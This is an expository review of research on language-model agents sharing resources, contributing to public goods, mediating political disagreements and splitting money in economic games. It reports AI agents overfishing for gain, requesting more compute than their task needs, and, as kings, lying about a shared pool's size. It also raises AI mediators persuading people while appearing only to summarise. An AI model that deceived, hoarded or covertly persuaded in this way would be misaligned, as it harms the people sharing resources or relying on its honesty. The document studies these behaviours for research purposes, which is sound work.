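A checker can compare an offer with the preferences an agent has on file, but it can't check whether those preferences match what the owner wants. In the two-issue game, suppose Ada values the first issue at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, while Ben values the first at 1 and the second at 2. Ada's agent misunderstands her and swaps her values. According to the preferences on file, both people now value the second issue more, and every complete division is worth 300 points in total, so every one appears efficient.

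The agents might then give Ada all of the second issue and Ben all of the first. According to the file, Ada gets 200 points and Ben 100, the highest total available. In fact each gets 100, for a total of 200. That is half the true maximum and less than an even split of everything would have given them.

Honest bidding has the same weakness. If an agent thinks its owner values an item at 90 when the true value is 50, it will honestly bid 90, beat a rival's bid of 65, pay 65 and leave its owner 15 worse off. Such mistakes are likely when agents learn what people want from short conversations, as they did in *Project Swap*.

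## Can models share a resource that can run out?

In the negotiations described so far, the amount of goods or money to divide didn't depend on how much anyone had taken before. In a fishery it does, because what people catch this month determines how much they can catch next month. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. Many people can draw on it, and whatever one takes is gone for the rest. Each person gains by taking more now, but if everyone does, the stock collapses and they all lose.

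### Five boats on a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this problem into GovSim, a test for language models. In one scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. A game lasts up to 12 months.

If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers to 100. The agents can repeat this every month and end the year with 120 tons each. If each catches 15, 25 tons remain and the lake recovers to 50. A second month at 15 each would take 75 tons, more than the lake then holds. If each catches 20, the lake is empty after one month.

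Overfishing is tempting to an individual because the others bear most of the loss. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons while the other four catch 10 each. The lake then recovers to only 80 tons. To bring it back to 100, the agents must leave 50 tons the following month, so they can catch only 6 each instead of 10. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains 6 tons, each of the others loses 4, and the group as a whole loses 10.

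In GovSim, all five agents run on the same model. Each chooses its catch privately, the program announces what everyone caught, and the agents then talk freely. They can't agree on a limit before the first catch. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across the three scenarios:

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months | Average total per agent (120 is the most they can sustain) |
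|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20–24 |

A total of 20 per agent means the group used up everything in the first month. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments on what helped and hurt the groups are still useful.

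Overuse rose by 22% when the researchers stopped the four best models from talking to each other. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. They rarely threatened each other. About 54% of their remarks were negotiation, 45% were information, and the remaining 1% were excuses or punishments.

These agreements were fragile, though. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total per agent nearly halved. In one of the better runs, the newcomer overfished in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it.

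### Could the models work out the limit?

An agent may overfish because it can't calculate the sustainable catch, or because it knows the limit and ignores it. Piatti and colleagues' evidence points mostly to the first explanation. They tested the models on separate skills, such as predicting next month's stock, and the models that scored best also kept the resources from running out for longest in the game. When a model had to choose a catch alone, it chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The link between test scores and the game is suggestive, but a generally stronger model would probably do better at both even if the tested skills didn't help it conserve the resource.

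The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months.

They describe this as moral reasoning, but the sentence also includes the sustainable limit, which the program calculates, so an agent can succeed by copying the number. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month without the extra sentence, but with it they lasted the whole year and caught 120 tons each, the most the lake could sustain. Since GPT-4o-mini held back once it had a number, greed is a poor explanation for its earlier failure. To find out whether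 the moral question adds anything, researchers would have to ask it without supplying the limit.

Agents can survive without managing the lake well. In the replication, GPT-4o agents lasted all 12 months but caught only 71 tons each, because they fished far less than they safely could. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 agents caught almost exactly 120 tons each.

Curvo and colleagues then tested a game with the same mathematical structure as the fishery, in which agents shared a house and had to remove trash before it made the house unlivable. Of the 11 models that played both games, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the trash game. If the models had failed only because they couldn't do the arithmetic, they should have done equally badly in both. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. They also point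 out that agents discussed taking turns in the trash game, as housemates do with chores, but never in the fishery. Another possibility is that the obvious first guess, dividing everything by five, empties the lake in the fishery but may just leave the house clean in the trash game.

### Do models that reason more contribute less?

In a public goods game, players pay into a common fund instead of taking from a common stock. Li and Shirado (2025) used groups of four in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. The program doubles the total contribution and divides it equally, so a contribution of 100 points returns 50 to the player who made it and gives 50 to each of the others. Each player earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole earns the most when everyone contributes. Because this version lasts only one round, players don't have to predict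 a future stock, and the game mostly tests whether a model will give up points to benefit the group.

Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, in 100 trials each:

| Company | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
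| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

The models in these pairs may differ in more than reasoning, since the companies trained some of them differently. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the paper's example, the last one was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". That instruction may explain some of the drop. The Claude result also shows that a model can reason at length and still contribute.

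In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on. The models weren't told the number of rounds, only that future interactions were uncertain.

### When one agent has more power

The agents in these games all had the same rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent more power. Four agents share a pool of $120, and what they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 a round. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, only the king sees the size of the pool, and it may lie to the others about it.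 The agents can't talk otherwise.

These are the shares of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs per entry:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

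Borah also tested whether six models understood the rules, with 50 questions per skill. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in the test, but in the game its king took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. Given a choice between taking the maximum now and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds, all six models chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time, so the failures in the game can't be put down to arithmetic.

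Clever selfishness doesn't explain them either. If z is what an agent takes in a round and R is what remains after everyone has taken, the agent earns

z/3 + R/4

When all four take $15, $60 remains and each earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, or 240 over 12 rounds. A king who in the first round takes all $75 left by the others earns 25 points and then nothing. A selfish king who planned ahead would wait until the last round to take everything, and in runs that survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly that. The kings that destroyed the pool at once hurt themselves as well as the others, although they could correctly answer questions about the better strategy.

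The high scores among equals don't show that models have become better at sharing, since the same model, GPT-4o-mini, emptied GovSim's lake in a month. Borah's game is easier because agents immediately earn points for what they leave in the pool, and no agent in a group of equals can take more than a quarter of it.

When agents have unequal needs, one that asks for too much can leave the others short. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, a 2026 paper on rules for groups of agents, four agents with different tasks request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. If they ask for too much in total, each receives a share in proportion to its request, and no request counts for more than 30. If the agents need 10, 20, 30 and 30 units, the system can supply them all. But if the first asks for 30 instead of 10, requests add up to 110, so it gets about 27 units and the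 others get about 18, 27 and 27. The first agent has 17 units it can't use, and the others have less than they need. Some agents in the experiment made this kind of request when told to maximise the whole group's welfare. They reasoned that high demand across the system justified asking for more than their own task needed.

### Do quotas and promises hold?

Curvo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes, share a lake with models that don't. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons said it had wanted to get ahead. A DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent promised to keep to it if the others did. GPT-4o-mini agents usually cut back after such conversations.

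Keeping the promise wasn't always enough, because a quota that suits a full lake is too high for a depleted one. If one of five agents catches 20 tons in the first month and every other catch is 10 tons, the lake starts the next three months with 80, 60 and 20 tons and is empty by the end of the fourth month. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average, close to this calculation. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all 12 months in every run, because the DeepSeek agents fished below the usual limit when the stock was low. With three or more overfishers, the lake usually collapsed within the first month, before a promise could help.

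A group can also elect a leader to propose a harvest policy. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Candidates write a policy and the other agents vote. The winner's policy serves as advice for that round, but each agent still chooses its own catch. The researchers also multiplied the remaining stock by a random number between 1 and 3, so agents can't know the sustainable catch in advance. They report that elected leadership raised the total harvest by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. A rise from 3.5 months to 8 would be an increase of that size, so the resource can still run out despite a large improvement.

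### Rewards, punishments and laws

Human groups often sustain cooperation by punishing people who don't contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do the same. Seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round, and each round they choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend one token to give another agent one token or remove three from it.

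Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. Llama agents almost always joined the group with sanctions, and o1-mini agents did so 28% of the time. The o3-mini agents at medium reasoning all joined it in every round, but contributed only 11.1 tokens on average.

People used 1.66 punishments for every reward. No model used more than 0.88, and GPT-4o never punished. Favoring rewards may be reasonable, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. In the one run of o3-mini at high reasoning, agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably destroyed more tokens than the group's cooperation produced.

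*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents pass binding laws. Five agents share a lake like GovSim's, but each needs 7 tons a round and is permanently removed if its catch and savings can't cover that. Agents write laws as short programs that can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel someone. A checker tests each law, which takes effect if a majority approves. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times in each condition.

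When the lake could supply 50 tons a round and the agents needed 35, no agent starved during the 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a second lake, whose supply eventually fell to 28 tons, the rates were 0% and 2.5%. Twenty-eight tons is exactly enough for four of the five agents, so in the long run the group needed outside resources or one fewer member.

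The agents did see this, but they rarely voted for it. Laws that named someone to expel made up 16.9% of all proposals, and only 1.6% of these laws passed. Many were also badly designed. In the shrinking lake, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two agents at once. Agents that would have been expelled voted yes 6% of the time, and those that would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time.

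Letting the models reason at length raised survival in the shrinking lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, though it had lowered contributions in the one-round public goods game. Incentives may explain the difference, since even a selfish agent needs the fish to last, while an agent in a one-round game gains nothing from a healthy group later. All 11 groups that survived with reasoning did so by removing members, which Rehm counts as success as long as nobody starves. Starting with 100 tons in a common treasury also raised survival to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 groups that survived with the treasury kept all five agents.

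Rehm also had the models vote on different versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent that would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the ballot didn't show which agent it would be. Most voters had understood the delayed version, since two thirds of their written reasons mentioned the expulsion.

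Instructions had an even larger effect than the form of the law. Under severe scarcity, agents voted for their own expulsion 34% of the time with no added instruction, 91% with an added sentence about their duty to the community, and 2.5% with an instruction to act in their own interest.

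## Can a model write a compromise between people who disagree?

A model can also propose terms that people with opposed views might all accept, without representing any party. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree.

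The machine tries to write a statement of common ground on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, defines common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another can therefore count as common ground.

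### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements. For each member, a second, smaller model reads that member's opinion alongside each draft and predicts how strongly the member would agree with the draft. These predictions rank the 16 drafts for each member, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the rankings.

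The members don't see the 15 losing drafts. The machine repeats the simulated election until it has several winners. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as four. The members rank the winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement from their rankings. Each member then writes a private critique of that statement. The machine drafts new statements from the members' opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and the members rank those too. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

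Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, further trained on opinions, ratings and rankings from earlier groups. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters and the predicting model has 1.4 billion. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that the trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer model that was prompted but not given this further training.

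The design comes from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). That system also drafted 16 statements and predicted each person's agreement, but it had no critique step. People preferred its statements to the best-liked opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that divided the group, one of its statements got at least mild agreement from everyone about 41% of the time.

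Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the system was using people's opinions or just writing statements that anyone would like. They secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, so the statements did depend on what members had written. Both groups rated the statements' quality about the same.

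### Do people prefer its statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

This is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although people still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which compares AI, human and no mediation in disputes with an AI buyer, also used crowdsourcing workers as its human mediators. Neither comparison shows how a model would do against a professional mediator.

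The mediator experiment left out the critique round, although critiques improve the machine's results. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision just because they have put more work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements that used the critiques alongside statements that ignored them. The groups gave higher ranks to the statements that used the critiques.

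The evidence on fairness is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the judges rated them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but there was no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

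### Whose views end up in the statement?

Tessler and colleagues also measured the minority's influence directly. They placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", using a model that turns text into numbers. If the minority is at 0 and the majority is at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the revised statements its weight was 0.36, more than its share. A plausible reason is that the first statement appeals to the majority, so most of the complaints come from the minority.

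These weights are averages, so some minorities may have had much less influence. A statement's place on the line also doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. If Ada opposes a lower voting age because she worries about pressure from parents, a statement could move toward her side without mentioning parents.

Dissenting views are easier to lose in a large group. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries represented people who thought they held a minority view less well than they represented everyone else. We can expect a short summary to lose some rare views, but this process also had no vote or critique round in which the minority could object.

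### The voting rule decides what counts as a compromise

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara disagree about whether to close their street to cars. They rank three drafts and rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7:

| Draft | Ada | Ben | Cara | Average rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close it every day | 1st (7) | 1st (7) | 3rd (2) | 5.3 | 2 |
| Close it at weekends | 2nd (5) | 2nd (5) | 2nd (5) | 5.0 | 5 |
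| Leave it open | 3rd (2) | 3rd (2) | 1st (7) | 3.7 | 2 |

Closing the street every day has the best average rating and the best average rank. Closing it at weekends is the least objectionable, since nobody ranks it last or rates it below 5. Both rules treat the three people equally, but they lead to different compromises.

The Schulze method picks any draft that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Here the winner is closing the street every day, which beats both alternatives two to one, and Cara's strong objection doesn't change the result.

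Bakker and colleagues used predicted agreement scores instead of rankings and combined them with a formula that can express either idea of compromise:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's agreement, n is the number of people and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the average, which gives the same choice as total welfare. At α = 1, W is the geometric mean, and as α grows further, W approaches the lowest score, which the maximin rule maximizes. In the street example, the choice switches to weekends when α reaches about 0.5.

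When Bakker and colleagues tried different values of α on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or the lowest. They suggest that maximising the average already takes account of the minority. The 16 drafts may also be too alike for the rule to matter, since they all come from one model.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that rankings leave less room for exaggeration than scores do. If Cara claims to rate the three drafts 1, 6 and 7 instead of 2, 5 and 7, the weekends draft gets the best average. Her ranking doesn't change, so the Schulze result doesn't either.

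Chooi and colleagues argue that a method for finding common ground should guarantee minorities some influence in every group, not just on average. They propose giving each coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 1 − t of the drafts to it. In a group of five, one person can therefore block a draft if she prefers more than 80% of the drafts to it. With 16 drafts, she can block the three she likes least, because she prefers at least 13 of the 16, or 81%, to each of them. On the street, Cara can't block any draft, because she prefers only two of the three drafts to her least favorite, and she would need to prefer more than two thirds.

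They tested voting rules on 100 simulated voters and 100 statements per topic, all generated by GPT-5-mini. Each rule was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They scored the winning statement by how much they would have to reduce every coalition's share before no coalition could block it. On abortion, where the gaps were largest, the reduction was 0.1 percentage points for a veto rule, 1.1 for Schulze and 8.7 for choosing the statement with the most first places. Schulze did much worse than the veto rule, but its winners were still close to what the guarantee requires. Real people might disagree more sharply than these simulated voters.

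In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply fairness while the model is writing instead of choosing among finished drafts. They search for the wording that most improves agreement for the person who agrees least.

### Agreement or persuasion?

People's own positions moved closer together after they used the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a larger gap means more agreement. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, going from a three-to-two split to four to one adds 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

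The gap stayed the same in 75 groups whose members only read each other's opinions, without any mediation. The convergence with mediation may not be specific to AI, though, because it also happened when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

Some of this convergence could be persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in conversation, and a model that writes well might persuade people to take a position while appearing only to summarise. Majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement compared with 20% to 26%.

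Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved more toward the majority when more of the statements they read leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is some evidence that slanted statements didn't persuade people, but it doesn't rule out persuasion by good wording, since a statement in the middle could still make one side's reasons sound better. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to statements that lean one way or the other and measure whether their members' views shift in that direction.

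Tessler and colleagues note that people may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't agree with it. In their surveys, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30% of discussions and hadn't changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of discussions they chose the group's statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought.

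### Bland statements and narrow choices

People easily accept a statement with almost no content. If Ada, Ben and Cara all endorse "we want a street that works for everyone", they still don't know whether cars may use it. The outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that empty statements weren't a serious problem in groups of five. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that they could become one in much larger groups.

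The essay's proposed remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then look for common ground among ten tables at a time. Nobody has shown that this works, and it could lose even more dissenting views. If two people at every table hold a view and each table's statement plays it down, a view that 200 residents share may never reach the later stages.

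Another objection is that people can rank only what the model drafts. According to the essay, the machine had no special mechanism for making its drafts diverse, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. People can ask for something different in their critiques, but the same model writes the revision.

In simulations, Chooi and colleagues asked GPT models to write common-ground statements for groups made up entirely of conservative voters. On abortion, statements written from the topic alone scored 28 percentage points, where lower is better, while a random statement from one of the voters scored 18. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its score to 11, but the veto rule, which chooses among the voters' own statements, stayed near zero. The model apparently wrote for the middle of the general population rather than the middle of this group.

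Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar bias in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that opinion shifted in a common direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between which way a group's statements leaned and which way its members moved. They conclude that bias in the model did not cause the shifts, but a non-significant result can't rule out a moderate effect.

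The assembly also replicated the main findings on endorsement and agreement, but the team behind the original experiment ran it. Chooi and colleagues, like Blair and Larson, propose changes to the method instead of repeating the experiment with new groups of people.

Some critics reject consensus as the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises endorsement may work against the free exchange he had in mind. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by how satisfied people are. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the machine's results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Private mediation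 removes those relationships, which matters most when people must later carry out what they agreed. For example, neighbours who have never spoken may endorse a statement about closing a street but find it harder to keep the street closed.

*Habermolt* (2026) further reduces direct contact between people by having AI representatives deliberate for them, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes more attention than most people can spare. These representatives could misunderstand the people they speak for, as the agents in Anthropic's book market did.

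### Dividing a public budget

A compromise about spending has to fit within a budget. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on participatory budgeting. They used 24 real sets of votes, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

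The models received the votes as numbers, as written descriptions, or not at all. In the last case, they had to use the projects and each voter's age, sex and education to infer what people wanted. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the real votes, so they are probably tidier than what residents would write themselves.

Damle and Faltings compared the results with a greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the affordable project with the most votes per dollar. Its allocation is usually close to the best feasible one, but not always the best. With $100,000 to spend, it would fund a $10,000 project with 20 votes and then have too little left for a $100,000 project with 75 votes.

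| What the models saw | Votes satisfied, relative to the greedy algorithm | Usable allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 67% | 80% |
| No votes, only facts about voters | 68% | 72% |
| Votes as written descriptions | 70% | 75% |

The best feasible allocation is at least as good as the greedy one, so the models' allocations were on average no more than about 70% as good as the best. The remaining allocations broke the budget or another instruction. Multiplying the two scores for each model and prompt, as Damle and Faltings do, gives an average of about half. Qwen2.5-72B did best, reaching 90% of the greedy result with numerical votes and one of the three prompts, though 22% of its allocations in that setting were unusable.

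Damle and Faltings take the similar scores in the three conditions as a sign that models can infer what a community wants. A simpler explanation is that the models mainly struggled to carry out the selection, so better information about the voters hardly helped. In one case, Llama stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, while the greedy algorithm spent $481,400.

The direct test of inference is also unconvincing. Damle and Faltings compared the top 75% of projects by predicted votes with the top 75% by real votes and found overlaps of 49% to 73%. Two random lists, each with three quarters of the projects, would overlap by 75% on average. Researchers could test whether the models learned anything from the facts about voters by replacing them with facts about other people and checking whether the allocations get worse.

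## How do models split a sum of money?

Economists study fairness with two simple games, in which a player only has to decide how much of a sum to give away or how little to accept. These games test a model's fairness better than a city budget does, because a model can get a budget wrong through bad arithmetic.

### The dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must take whatever is offered. A player who cares only about money keeps everything. People give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 review by Engel. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses that review as its human benchmark.

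In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any amount above zero, so a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. People typically offer 40% to 50%, as Araujo and Uhlig (2026) note in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*

An offer of half in the ultimatum game is hard to interpret, because the proposer may care about equality or may just fear a refusal. The dictator game rules out the second motive, because the recipient can't refuse. Refusals in the ultimatum game are also informative, because the responder always gives up money by refusing.

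### A formula for disliking inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 that describes both kinds of behaviour. A player who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α is how much the player dislikes getting less than others, and β is how much the player dislikes getting more. Both are zero for a purely selfish player.

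Suppose the players divide 100 and a responder with α = 0.5 gets an offer of s, where s is below 50. Accepting is worth s − 0.5 × (100 − 2s), or 2s − 50. Refusing is worth zero, since both players then have nothing. The responder therefore rejects any offer under 25. For other values of α, the lowest acceptable offer is 100α/(1 + 2α), which gets closer to 50 as α grows.

A dictator who gives away g out of 100, up to half, has a utility of 100 − g − β × (100 − 2g). Each unit given costs the dictator 1 and narrows the gap between the players by 2, so giving raises utility when β is above 0.5. Giving half is worth 50 whatever β is, while keeping everything is worth 40 when β is 0.6 and 60 when β is 0.4.

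The formula leads a dictator to give either half or nothing. Giving more than half leaves the dictator with less money and also behind the other player. To produce an average of 28%, 56% of people would have to give half and the rest nothing, but real dictators also choose amounts in between.

### What do models offer and accept?

The discussion paper *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, Heidelberg University, 2025) compared 17 open models with 4,166 people in an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers could offer €20 or €8, and responders chose whether to accept €8. The prompts assigned each model one of five levels of selfishness, while the people's levels came from a personality questionnaire.

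| | Least selfish level | Most selfish level | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that offered half | 91% | 17% | 53% |
| People who offered half | 90% | 34% | 81% |
| Models that accepted €8 | 69% | 75% | 80% |
| People who accepted €8 | unclear | unclear | 81% |

(The paper contradicts itself on whether more selfish people accept the low offer more often or less often.)

The 53% gives equal weight to five assigned personalities, so it doesn't measure the models' normal behaviour. Most of the people must have been near the unselfish end, since their overall rate is so close to 90%. The prompts also nearly determined the answer. The least selfish description included the words "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain", and the prompt contained a sample answer that gave this as the reason for choosing the even split. The fall from 91% to 17% therefore shows mainly that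 models follow the personality they are assigned.

Ferraz and colleagues also tested the models without a personality, but told them to consider only payoffs and the chance of acceptance, which isn't a neutral instruction either. The acceptance rates are easier to compare with the formula. Accepting €8 when the other player gets €32 is worth 8 − 24α, so a player who accepts has an α of at most 1/3. About four fifths of the models' decisions and of the people's were consistent with an α that low.

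Araujo and Uhlig didn't assign personalities. They asked six models for an offer and for the lowest share they would accept, varying the sum from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, against a human or another AI. These are the averages, with the α that would produce each model's lowest acceptable share:

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
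|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

GPT-5 mini's choices are close to purely self-interested, though that isn't always profitable. When it advised a person on what to offer another person, it recommended about 3.5%, far below the 20% that most people accepted in the Heidelberg comparison.

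At the other extreme, two small models offered well over half. Araujo and Uhlig call this an altruistic mode and suspect that training for helpfulness causes it. The models often explained their offers by the risk of refusal instead. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to an AI, so that the person would probably get something. If this explanation is accurate, the model misjudged the risk rather than being generous.

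Llama 3.3 offered 44% of the money on average, similar to a typical human offer, but its offers varied widely with its role. With $10 at stake and an AI responder, it offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a human.

### Do reasoning models give less?

In the dictator game they usually do. Li and Shirado, whose public goods game showed reasoning models contributing less, also gave the same models 100 points to divide with a partner who had none:

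| Ordinary model | Gave | Reasoning model | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | o1 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | DeepSeek-R1 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% |

GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of 100 trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16. Even so, the reasoning models were about as generous as people or more so, and the non-reasoning models behaved less like people.

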